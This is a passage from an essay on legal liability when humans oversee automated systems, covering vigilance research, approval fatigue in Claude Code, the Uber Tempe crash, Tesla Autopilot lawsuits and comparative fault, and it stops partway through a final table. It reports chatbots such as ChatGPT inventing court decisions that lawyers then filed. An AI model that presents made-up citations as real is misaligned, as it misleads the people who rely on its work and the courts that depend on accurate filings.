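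Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, declines quickly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. According to the research review in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), people also detect automation failures less well when failures are rare, so a more reliable system tends to have a less watchful overseer. Researchers have found this complacency in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. The NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for its failures.

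Experts who have time to think are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, and even the most experienced got only 46%.

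Training in the limits of AI does not seem to remove the bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. Every doctor could consult a chatbot's recommendations on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, against 85% for the others. Both studies show that doctors often fail to catch an AI tool's mistakes when they review its recommendations, which is the situation that produces a lawsuit. They do not show that doctors do worse with AI overall, because both contained far more errors than a hospital would accept in a real tool.

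Doctors can also err in the opposite direction. Selbst describes "alert fatigue" among doctors whose software issues so many unnecessary warnings about possible drug interactions that they ignore the warnings or turn them off. The software also records its warnings, and a patient's lawyer can use that record later.

Users of AI agents face a similar stream of requests. For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A test by Anthropic gives better evidence of how well people review commands. The participants caught a dangerous command only 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax,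 a website for software developers. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had a stake in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default. But the decline within a session fits older research on vigilance, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier described the same problem as "approval fatigue". Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans carefully and approve single commands by reflex. Part of the difference may instead arise because users can reject a safe plan when they want something else.

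Experienced users rely less on approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the same study on jc-aiwiki puts the share above 40% among users with 750 or more sessions. These users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. So a user who has switched off approvals isn't necessarily more careless. They may have replaced a check they performed badly with one they perform better, though the study does not establish how many dangerous actions either method stops.

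### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame accidents involving automation on whichever human was closest. When that person had little control over the system, she calls the result a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, whether or not anyone intends it.

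One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed directly how much water was left, and the operators, faced with misleading readings and many alarms, concluded there was too much. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Elish does not deny that they erred, but she criticises newspapers and the presidential commission for emphasising "human error" when the plant's designers had left out such an instrument and its managers had put up with weeks of trouble from a clogged filter.

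Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Automation had taken over the routine flying that would have helped prepare them for the emergencies they still had to handle.

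Surveys suggest that the public does assign blame in this way. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blamed distracted drivers no less when they thought the drivers were less able to react. Htin describes how social workers who use risk scores can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child is hurt, and for the bias if they follow a biased score.

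Elish's argument is about assigning responsibility accurately. It doesn't excuse all operators, since an operator with limited control may still have misused it. But it suggests asking, after any accident, whether the people who designed the operator's job had more power to prevent the harm than the operator did.

### Errors that an overseer cannot recognise

Selbst's objection to negligence is that an overseer may be unable to tell when the AI is wrong. He distinguishes AI that imitates a human ability, such as software that recognises pedestrians, from AI that is meant to exceed one, such as a system that recommends a treatment from patterns in a million patient records. Anyone watching can tell when the software has missed a pedestrian. But if the medical system suggests a rare diagnosis that the doctor had not considered, the doctor has no principled basis for accepting or rejecting it,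 because the system is useful precisely when it finds what doctors miss. The first evidence of an error may be harm to the patient.

Selbst thinks a court then has two options, neither of which is really negligence. It can hold the doctor liable for every error the tool makes, which amounts to strict liability, or excuse the doctor for any error that a human could not have detected. He expects courts to prefer the second, so that injured patients will regularly lose their cases, because errors that used to be a doctor's fault will have become a statistical property of the software.

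Selbst concedes that his argument does not fit the legal doctrine of foreseeability very well. Misdiagnosis is an obvious risk of diagnostic software, and the law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how it happens. But he argues that knowing a tool is wrong in 3% of cases does not help a doctor who cannot tell which cases those are.

He also sees ways that errors may become detectable. Researchers built one model of pneumonia risk so that people could inspect the relationships it had learned, and found that it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the data had done well because they sought help early and hospitals treated them urgently. A doctor who can see that the model treats asthma as protective has good reason to overrule it, and might be negligent not to. If the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctor would not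 have known whether to believe it. Experience can also help. Staff at Duke University's hospitals developed a sense of a sepsis warning system's strengths and weaknesses after using it for some time.

General-purpose agents make harm harder to foresee. Selbst (2020) assumed that AI tools would have a single purpose, so the kinds of harm would stay familiar, but he noted that more versatile systems might change this. Agents that can use many tools are now common. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, observes that harm may come about in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. But *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that a defendant should not escape liability merely because the harm came about in a new or obscure way. The article is about developers, but part of the argument applies to users. Someone who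 gives an agent permission to delete files in a company's main database can foresee data loss, even if they could not have guessed which misunderstanding would cause it.

### Why overseers should still answer for some errors

Overseers usually choose whether to use the system, or at least when to use it. A driver can decide not to switch on driver assistance when tired, and a lawyer can do the research without a chatbot. Selbst himself thinks that whether it is reasonable to rely on an undetectable judgment has to depend largely on whether it was reasonable to adopt the tool. He also opposes moving all liability to manufacturers, because professionals could then shed their duties of care "by buying a fancier computer".

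The developer has usually told the overseer about the system's limits as well. Such warnings help the overseer know where to pay attention, though they can't speed up anyone's reactions. When harm is imminent, the overseer may be the only person able to stop it. In San Antonio, for example, Ford's engineers could not have braked the car. Liability for missed interventions also gives drivers a reason to keep looking at the road.

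These arguments are stronger for some overseers than for others. A private motorist who buys a hands-free system has chosen it freely. A hospital doctor may have to use whatever software management has bought, and a junior employee who approves an agent's actions all day has probably had no say in how many there are to approve. Being the only person present is also a weak reason for blame if someone else arranged it that way. This issue was part of the dispute over the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving test car.

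### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph with a safety driver behind the wheel. It struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the safety driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

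The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and from then on the pedestrian would have been in the normal field of view. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. On the NTSB's figures, an instant response was not necessary, but two to four seconds is close to the average takeover time in experiments, and this car gave no alarm. A driver who was watching the road but whose mind was wandering might also have reacted too late.

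The NTSB was at least as critical of Uber. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, and it could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. When it detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid needless emergency stops. After that second, it would brake hard only if this would prevent the crash altogether, which was no longer possible.

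Uber had also removed several safeguards:

- It disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.
- About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which also meant that the driver sometimes had to look away from the road to log events on a tablet.
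- It had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to guard against complacency; the pedestrian's crossing where she did; and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, decided whether to charge Uber because the local office had previously worked with the company. In a March 2019 letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The local prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded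 guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyer told the court that, with no second employee in the car, it was "not a question of if but when". The defence also disputed the account of her phone use, saying she had been reading work messages while the programme played on another phone on the passenger seat.

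Htin regards the driver as a "liability sponge" and her distraction as what happens to any brain given too little to do. The NTSB, too, called her prolonged distraction a "typical effect" of complacency. But behaviour that is typical of a workforce may still be avoidable for an individual driver. Even a driver who can't help daydreaming can easily avoid playing a television programme during a shift, and Uber had forbidden its drivers to use phones. If the NTSB's account is right, she was at fault for choosing to play one, even if it is uncertain whether she could otherwise have stopped in time. The predictability of that choice counts chiefly against Uber, which could have expected some of its 254 drivers to make it and had the cameras to find out.

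Elish's concept therefore fits the outcome in Tempe better than it fits the driver's conduct. She did something wrong, but she was the only one to face criminal punishment for a death that several decisions at Uber had made more likely. This is partly because a criminal charge is much easier to prove against one person with a phone than against a company whose carelessness was spread over many employees. Uber still faced civil claims, and settled quickly with the victim's family.

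### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers who file court papers written with AI have had little success blaming the software. Chatbots sometimes invent judgments with plausible names and quotations. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a New York case against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief that relied on six decisions invented by ChatGPT. They stood by the decisions even after the airline's lawyers and the court could not find them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

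Penalties have since grown. In Lacey v. State Farm (2025), a retired judge supervising part of an insurance dispute ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. He had found their brief persuasive until he looked up the authorities it cited and found that some did not exist. In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after one added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The other two had not used ChatGPT but had put their names to the filings without checking them either.

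The courts in these cases were enforcing their own rules and lawyers' professional duties, not deciding negligence claims. Some sanctions require bad faith, which the judge in Mata found. But the central federal rule resembles a negligence standard, since it requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a document. Looking up a cited case takes a minute or two in a database that most lawyers already have, and the result is nearly conclusive about whether the case exists. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer, but lawyers are trained to do that.

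The lawyer also doesn't need to sustain attention, which is what psychologists mean by vigilance. Nothing happens until the document is filed, so the lawyer can check the citations in any order, take a break or give the list to a colleague. Automation bias may explain why lawyers trust a fluent brief, but routinely looking up every citation works even when the lawyer suspects nothing. The safety driver in Tempe had no equivalent routine that would have completed the task of supervising the car.

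### Matching fault to the capacity to check

Fault should depend on what the overseer could really have checked, and the formal power to intervene is a poor measure of that. The Hand formula can express this with one more term. If a check would catch only a fraction q of the errors, its benefit is q × P × L, and omitting it is careless only if

B < q × P × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that carefully reading an agent's request to run a command takes a minute of the user's time, worth $1. One command in 10,000 is dangerous and does $50,000 of damage, so the expected loss per command is $5. If careful reading catches every dangerous command, it saves far more than the time is worth, and a user who skips it is careless. If it catches only one in ten, it prevents an average of 50 cents of damage per command, which is less than the time is worth, and a reasonable user would skip it.

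q should be based on how well people do when they make a proper effort. Otherwise overseers could lower the standard by all being careless. Anthropic's figure of 13.6% probably understates what its testers could have caught if they had concentrated on a single command, but it may be a fair standard for the two-hundredth request of the day. A court would need evidence of how well people do the actual task under working conditions, and for most AI tools that evidence does not yet exist.

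An overseer's capacity also changes over time, so a court shouldn't look only at the last few seconds. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot brake, but courts have long found such drivers negligent for continuing to drive when they felt drowsy. An overseer who could not have reacted at the end may likewise have been careless earlier, by picking up a phone or muting the alerts. An AI agent's user may be unable to judge the two-hundredth command and still be at fault for having given the agent access to files it did not need. The user decides on access once, with time to think, and restricting it limits the damage from errors that nobody notices.

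This supports judging drivers strictly for deliberate distraction and more leniently for slow reactions. The stopped car was in clear view of the San Antonio driver for about twelve seconds, so even someone much slower than average could have avoided it by looking up. If software suddenly steers a car towards a cyclist half a second away, the driver's failure to correct it is not evidence of carelessness. It makes sense to hold doctors liable for missing an error that a competent doctor could see, such as a fracture the software overlooked. Where the software relies on patterns that no doctor can see, a court should ask whether the doctor had good reason to use it for that patient.

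A low value of q usually results from how other people set up the overseer's work. Uber lowered q by taking the second person out of the car, and raised it after the crash by restoring that person and installing a camera that warned drivers who looked away for several seconds. A developer also raises q by sending its users fewer and clearer requests for approval. An overseer may therefore have a good defence if somebody else made the checking too hard.

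## When is the developer at fault for a failure that a human was supposed to catch?

A developer can be at fault for such a failure if it designed the system badly, gave inadequate warnings about its limits, or misrepresented what it can do. The plaintiffs in the Benavides case made all three claims against Tesla. A driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, had bent down for his phone and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two pedestrians. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims a jury should hear.

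The plaintiffs also suggested that mistakes in AI software might be manufacturing defects, for which liability is strict. The court rejected this because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the software in this car differed from what Tesla intended. If every car runs the same flawed software, a claimant has to argue that the design is defective.

### Two tests for a defective design

Florida courts let claimants prove a design defect under either of two tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Many other states require evidence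 of an alternative design.

The consumer-expectation test is easier to satisfy. Tesla objected that one of the plaintiffs' experts could not explain how the car's collision warning should have worked, but the court held that she didn't have to. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle but did not brake or sound an alarm, and a jury could find that consumers would have expected more.

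But it is hard to say what ordinary consumers expect from a new technology. The Key Largo driver thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car. In a Tesla survey, nearly 7% of respondents believed the name meant the car could drive itself, so most apparently did not. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that consumers in 2019 knew they had to supervise the system. On this view, they would not have expected the car to take control back from a driver who was pressing the accelerator, as the Key Largo driver was. The test works well against a company that oversells its product, but it gives little guidance on how safe an honestly described system has to be.

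The risk-utility test gives more guidance but requires more evidence. Insurance Journal (2026) reports on a driver who blamed her crash on her Tesla's touchscreen and lost without a trial. She had no expert witness and no evidence that a safer design was feasible.

### Monitoring the driver's attention

The plaintiffs in Benavides alleged that Tesla's system for checking drivers' attention was defective. Tesla's 2019 cars inferred attention from the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, so a driver could pass the check while looking elsewhere. After an earlier crash, the NTSB had called this method a "poor surrogate". In the last 20 seconds before the Key Largo crash, the car registered hands on the wheel throughout. Tesla argued that any delay in its hands-off alerts was therefore irrelevant. The court thought this fact also helped the plaintiffs, because the driver had satisfied the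 sensor while reaching for his phone.

The alternative design was a camera that watches the driver's face. The plaintiffs' expert testified that other manufacturers often used one, while the Chamber of Commerce maintains that such cameras were not customary in 2019. A Florida statute requires juries to judge a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. But following industry standards is evidence that a design was sound and does not prove it, because a whole industry can be careless.

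Next comes the question of how much harm the alternative would prevent, and at what cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera adds $100 to the price of a car and lowers the chance of a fatal crash over the car's life from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 30,000. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the camera prevents an expected loss of

$10,000,000 × (1/20,000 − 1/30,000) ≈ $167

and the company should fit it. False alarms are a cost too. If they annoy the average driver as much as losing $80 would, the total cost is $180 and the camera is no longer worth fitting. A manufacturer that wants to defend its choice therefore needs evidence about how often the alarms would go off unnecessarily.

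Ford's camera in the San Antonio car shows that a developer can satisfy this test in general and still fail it on a detail, such as how short a glance resets the distraction timer. Requiring a longer glance would probably require little more than a software change and cause some additional false alarms.

### Blocking use on unsuitable roads

The other design choice is where the system will work. Engineers call the conditions they designed a system for its operational design domain. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. But drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including on the unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, where people often walked and parked.

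The risk and the alternative were both easy to identify. Tesla's own manual described the risk, and General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers adopt such restrictions, and Tesla's expert admitted that Tesla could have done so. Tesla replied that Super Cruise was a hands-off system, and that SAE guidance for level 2 cars left the driver to decide when to use which features.

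Blocking Autosteer on certain roads costs almost nothing to build, so the main drawback is that drivers lose its assistance there. If attentive drivers crash less with Autosteer than without it on country roads, blocking it there could lead to more deaths. According to figures Tesla published, cars on Autopilot were far safer than cars without it, but the plaintiffs disputed those figures. A fair comparison would need crash rates with and without the system on the same kind of road, because highways have fewer crashes per mile either way.

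The plaintiffs' weakest point was causation. Their experts conceded that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped this driver from speeding, and that he might have dropped his phone and crashed anyway. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The court still let the claim go to the jury because there was evidence that Autopilot had made him complacent and that he would probably have paid more attention without it. The claim therefore did not depend on the block physically preventing the crash. The jury could also have reasoned that a driver who has to steer is less likely to duck below the dashboard at 62 mph.

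### Why a warning may not be enough

The Restatement (Second) of Torts allowed a seller to assume that people would heed a warning, so a product that was safe when they did was not defective. The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, rejects this and requires a company to design out a danger when it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk.

The newer rule suits driver assistance particularly well. A warning can tell people something they don't know, but it cannot make them more vigilant two hours later. With every uneventful mile, drivers also become more inclined to think the warning was exaggerated. The Chamber of Commerce argues that requiring more warnings would lead consumers to ignore all of them. That is a reasonable argument against longer manuals, but it also strengthens the case for relying on design.

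Claimants can also challenge the warnings themselves. A company need not warn of obvious dangers, and Tesla said that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida instead considered whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. It concluded that a jury could find they did not, given Tesla's publicity.

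The court was also unimpressed by the messages on the car's screen, which told the driver to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. They didn't mention that he might otherwise kill someone, so they were closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention serious injury and death, but the driver had never read it, which in Florida would normally defeat a claim that a warning was inadequate. The plaintiffs avoided this rule by arguing that Tesla had made the electronic manual hard to find, which could make the failure to read it Tesla's fault.

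### Foreseeable misuse and the instruction to stay alert

A developer can be at fault even if the user ignored instructions, because a manufacturer has to allow for foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. A company that tells drivers to stay alert shows that it expects some of them not to. Developers often argue, usually correctly, that the accident would not have happened if the user had followed instructions. In Benavides, the parties agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

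Aircraft autopilot manufacturers have relied on such instructions more successfully. *Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) describes how careful disclaimers and aggressive litigation protected these manufacturers in early cases. Airlines rather than manufacturers still generally pay for autopilot accidents, partly because regulators approve the equipment and partly because pilots have a duty to monitor and override it. But pilots are trained professionals whose employers supervise them, whereas Tesla's experts acknowledged that its customers learned to use Autopilot mainly by trial and error.

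A developer may also know a particular user's habits. In the three months before the crash, the Key Largo driver's car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not restrict his use much further. One of the plaintiffs' experts proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three lockouts. Under that rule, this driver would probably have been without Autosteer for much of those three months.

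Foreseeability alone cannot decide these cases, since manufacturers can foresee almost any misuse. People have hung weights on steering wheels to fool the sensors, for instance, and it would be odd to make a company pay whenever someone finds a new way to do this. The court accepted that a manufacturer is not an insurer and need not make a product incapable of causing injury. The developer's position is weakest when the product encourages the misuse and a cheap change would reduce it. An AI agent that interrupts its user with hundreds of trivial requests for approval may meet both conditions, even if its terms of use require the user to review each one.

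### Mendoza v. Tesla and the name "Autopilot"

At about 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023, a 2014 Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran into a fire truck at about 70 mph. The truck was parked across lanes of Interstate 680 in California, at the scene of an earlier accident. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother. A lawsuit alleged that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled Mendoza Martinez into trusting the car too much.

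In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the misrepresentation claims to proceed. Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", especially since the complaint alleged that Tesla employees had worried about it and that German regulators had asked the company to change it. He also thought Musk's statements could support a claim, including his 2016 remark that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. The car was older than the remark, but the remark could still apply to it because Tesla could update its software remotely. Musk's predictions might also support a claim. Courts don't usually treat a wrong prediction as fraud, but consumers may reasonably rely on someone who appears to have special knowledge.

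The ruling was narrower than some news coverage suggested. Chhabria was deciding only whether the complaint described a valid claim, so he assumed its allegations were true. The name was also the only statement the plaintiffs specified that Mendoza had relied on. To use Musk's remarks at trial, they would have needed evidence that Mendoza relied on them, which is hard to find when the driver is dead. Chhabria dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had concealed facts, but let the plaintiffs amend it.

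No jury decided whether the name misled Mendoza. The parties settled on confidential terms, as Lambert (2026) reported on 2 September in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* adds that Tesla had blamed the driver for ignoring warnings in the manual and the car. The settlement is not an admission of fault, and a company may settle only because a trial is unpredictable.

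Misrepresentation is a weak claim for bystanders because they must prove that they relied on what the developer said. In Benavides, the court dismissed the pedestrians' claim for negligent misrepresentation because they had not relied on anything Tesla told them. They could still use Tesla's advertising as evidence on their other claims. Whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would think, so it did not matter whether this driver had seen the advertisements.

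### Can a warning to the doctor protect the developer?

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer of prescription drugs meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. The name comes from a 1966 federal appeal, Sterling Drug v. Cornish. Most American states accept the doctrine for prescription devices as well as drugs. The reasoning is that patients can obtain these products only through a doctor, who knows their condition and can weigh the risks for them. A patient can still sue if the warning to the doctor was inadequate, but usually has to show that a better one would have changed the doctor's decision.

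Courts have made exceptions where the doctor does not really perform this role. In some mass vaccination programmes, for example, nobody assessed recipients individually, so courts required manufacturers to ensure that they were warned directly. In Perez v. Wyeth (1999), New Jersey's highest court held that the doctrine did not protect a company that had advertised a contraceptive directly to patients.

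It would make sense for the doctrine to protect the developer of software that reads scans only for errors that the developer's warning helped a competent doctor to avoid. The doctrine seems to fit such software because a patient never uses it and may not know it exists, but the doctrine also assumes that the doctor can use the warning to make a better decision. If the developer warns that the software misreads scans of patients with metal implants, the doctor can disregard its output for those patients. A bare error rate gives the doctor no such help, as Selbst pointed out.

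The warning also has to reach the doctor. Hospitals often buy software centrally, and a warning that stays with the purchasing department doesn't help the radiologist. The doctrine has no basis when someone asks a chatbot about their own symptoms, because no doctor is involved. It fits legal research better, at least by analogy, because a lawyer who knows that a chatbot invents cases can look up each citation. Even where the doctrine applies, it is a defense only to the claim about warnings and generally doesn't bar a claim about the design.

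### Judging the machine as a careful driver

Proving a design defect may take several experts and years of argument about software. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose a simpler approach, in which the law would treat the automated system as a fictional "Computer Driver". A court could find it negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) similarly argues that people may reasonably expect a machine that replaces a human to do the task as safely as a human would.

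The Tempe crash would be a fairly easy case. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe, so a jury could find Uber's software negligent without examining how it classified objects. Ford's software in San Antonio would probably fail the test too, since another motorist had avoided the Honda, even if no collision avoidance system of the time could have done so. Under this standard, a developer could not excuse poor driving by citing the limits of its technology, and would have to keep the system from driving in conditions it could not handle.

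At level 2, the developer will reply that the human was supposed to be driving. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) therefore propose rules for when responsibility passes from the machine to the human, and they want clear conditions for finding the human negligent. Otherwise, they argue, the complexity of shared driving could become an "overbroad liability shield" in cases where a human who drove as the machine did would be liable.

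The main objection to comparing software with a careful human driver is that the two make different kinds of mistakes. Guerra and colleagues argue that human negligence and machine error are not equivalent risks, and expect machines to cause far less harm overall. Alcohol can't impair software, but software may miss a stopped car that any sober driver would see. If courts make the comparison one crash at a time, they will count the software's unusual errors but not the ordinary ones it avoids.

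Whether this is unfair depends on how many people the software kills. Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year on certain roads, 60 through carelessness and 40 in accidents that no careful driver could have avoided. Software that replaces them kills 70, all in situations that a careful driver would have handled. It saves 30 lives, but its developer is liable for 70 deaths, while the drivers were liable for 60. If the software killed only 50, its developer would be liable for fewer deaths than the drivers were. So the standard could discourage software that is somewhat safer than humans, but not software that is much safer.

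The standard can also be too lenient. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a car whose software has no information that a stretch of road is unusually slippery. A careful human new to the area wouldn't know either, so the software would not be negligent. But a developer could have its cars share data on road conditions, which human drivers cannot easily do. Claimants would still need the risk-utility test for precautions that only a machine can take.

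### Would liability deter systems that save lives?

Developers' main reply is that liability for reckless users will keep useful technology off the market. The US Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups made this argument in July 2026, calling verdicts like the one in Benavides an "innovation tax". Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury in that case found Tesla 33% responsible. The groups say the plaintiffs faulted Tesla for omitting further safeguards only because it offered driver assistance at all, so offering none might have better protected it from lawsuits. They add that safeguards can also cause crashes, since a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for imaginary ones and be hit from behind. And jurors who know how a crash ended may think the danger was more obvious than it was.

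The argument depends on two factual claims, that these systems save lives and that liability would deter companies from selling them. To support the first, the brief cites the federal road safety regulator on the potential of driver assistance in general, but the evidence differs between technologies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, credits automatic emergency braking with cutting rear-end crashes by about half. In 2024 it reported little evidence that partial automation, the category that includes Autopilot, prevents crashes.

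The brief contains no measurements for the second claim, and the best support for it comes from other industries. Several American companies stopped making vaccines in the 1980s amid many lawsuits. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and resumed only after Congress limited manufacturers' liability in 1994, though demand for small aircraft had also collapsed, so lawsuits were probably not the only reason. Carmakers have not yet pulled back in the same way. General Motors still plans to sell its "eyes-off" system, although other companies may have dropped projects without announcing it.

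A company that fears liability for a missing safeguard can add the safeguard, which is often cheaper than withdrawing the product. The deterrence argument is therefore weak against claims that a company should have monitored drivers or blocked use of the system on unsuitable roads, where reasonable alternatives existed. It is stronger against a claim that a car should have had an ability that no car had at the time. In Tesla v. Banner (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages partly because Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that did not exist and that it had not advertised.

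## How is the loss divided when both are at fault?

Most American states now use comparative fault, but the same percentages of fault can lead to very different payments in different states, depending on who was hurt and who can pay. Suppose an accident under shared control causes a $1 million loss, and a jury finds the overseer 67% at fault and the developer 33%. A Miami jury chose those percentages in Benavides v. Tesla, but punitive damages then changed who owed most of the money.

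### When the overseer is the victim

Pure comparative fault reduces an injured person's claim by their percentage of fault. Under this rule, the overseer in the example would recover $330,000 from the developer. California, New York and a few other states have it. Most states have a modified version, which reduces the claim in the same way but ends it once the claimant's fault reaches 50% in some states or exceeds 50% in others. A few states keep the old rule that any fault by the claimant bars the whole claim.

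On a loss of $1 million, an injured overseer would recover the following from the developer:

| Rule | Overseer 67% at fault | Overseer 50% at fault | Overseer 33% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $330,000 | $500,000 | $670,000 |
| Modified, claim fails above 50% | Nothing | $500,000 | $670,000 |
| Modified, claim fails at 50% | Nothing | Nothing | $670,000 |
| Complete bar | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

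The threshold matters to developers of driver assistance because the people hurt are often the drivers. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that such a driver's claim would fail in most states if fault were divided as it was in Benavides. In those states, a developer pays nothing for a driver's injuries if the jury puts most of the fault on the driver.

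Florida still had pure comparative fault in 2019, so if the Key Largo driver had been the one injured, he could have claimed a third of his loss from Tesla. The state adopted a modified rule in 2023, and a driver in his position today would get nothing.

### When the overseer cannot pay

Now suppose the victim is a bystander who did nothing wrong. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage, so the bystander has to collect $670,000 from the overseer and $330,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the bystander can collect the full $1 million from either of them. A defendant that pays more than its percentage then has a right of contribution, which lets it recover the excess from the other defendant. A developer that had paid everything could claim $670,000 from the overseer. If both defendants can pay, the final division is the same under either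 rule.

The two rules produce different results when the overseer has no money and little insurance. This can happen with private motorists. In 2019, for instance, Florida did not require most drivers to insure against injuries they caused to other people. Under several liability, the bystander does not receive the overseer's $670,000 share. Joint and several liability makes the developer pay that share, and the developer's claim against the overseer for contribution is worthless.

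Many states have adopted a compromise. In Texas, a defendant is usually jointly liable only if its share of the fault exceeds 50%. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each is liable only for its own share of pain and other non-economic losses. The table assumes that the overseer has no assets and that $400,000 of the loss is economic.

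| Rule | Developer pays | Bystander goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $330,000 | $670,000 |
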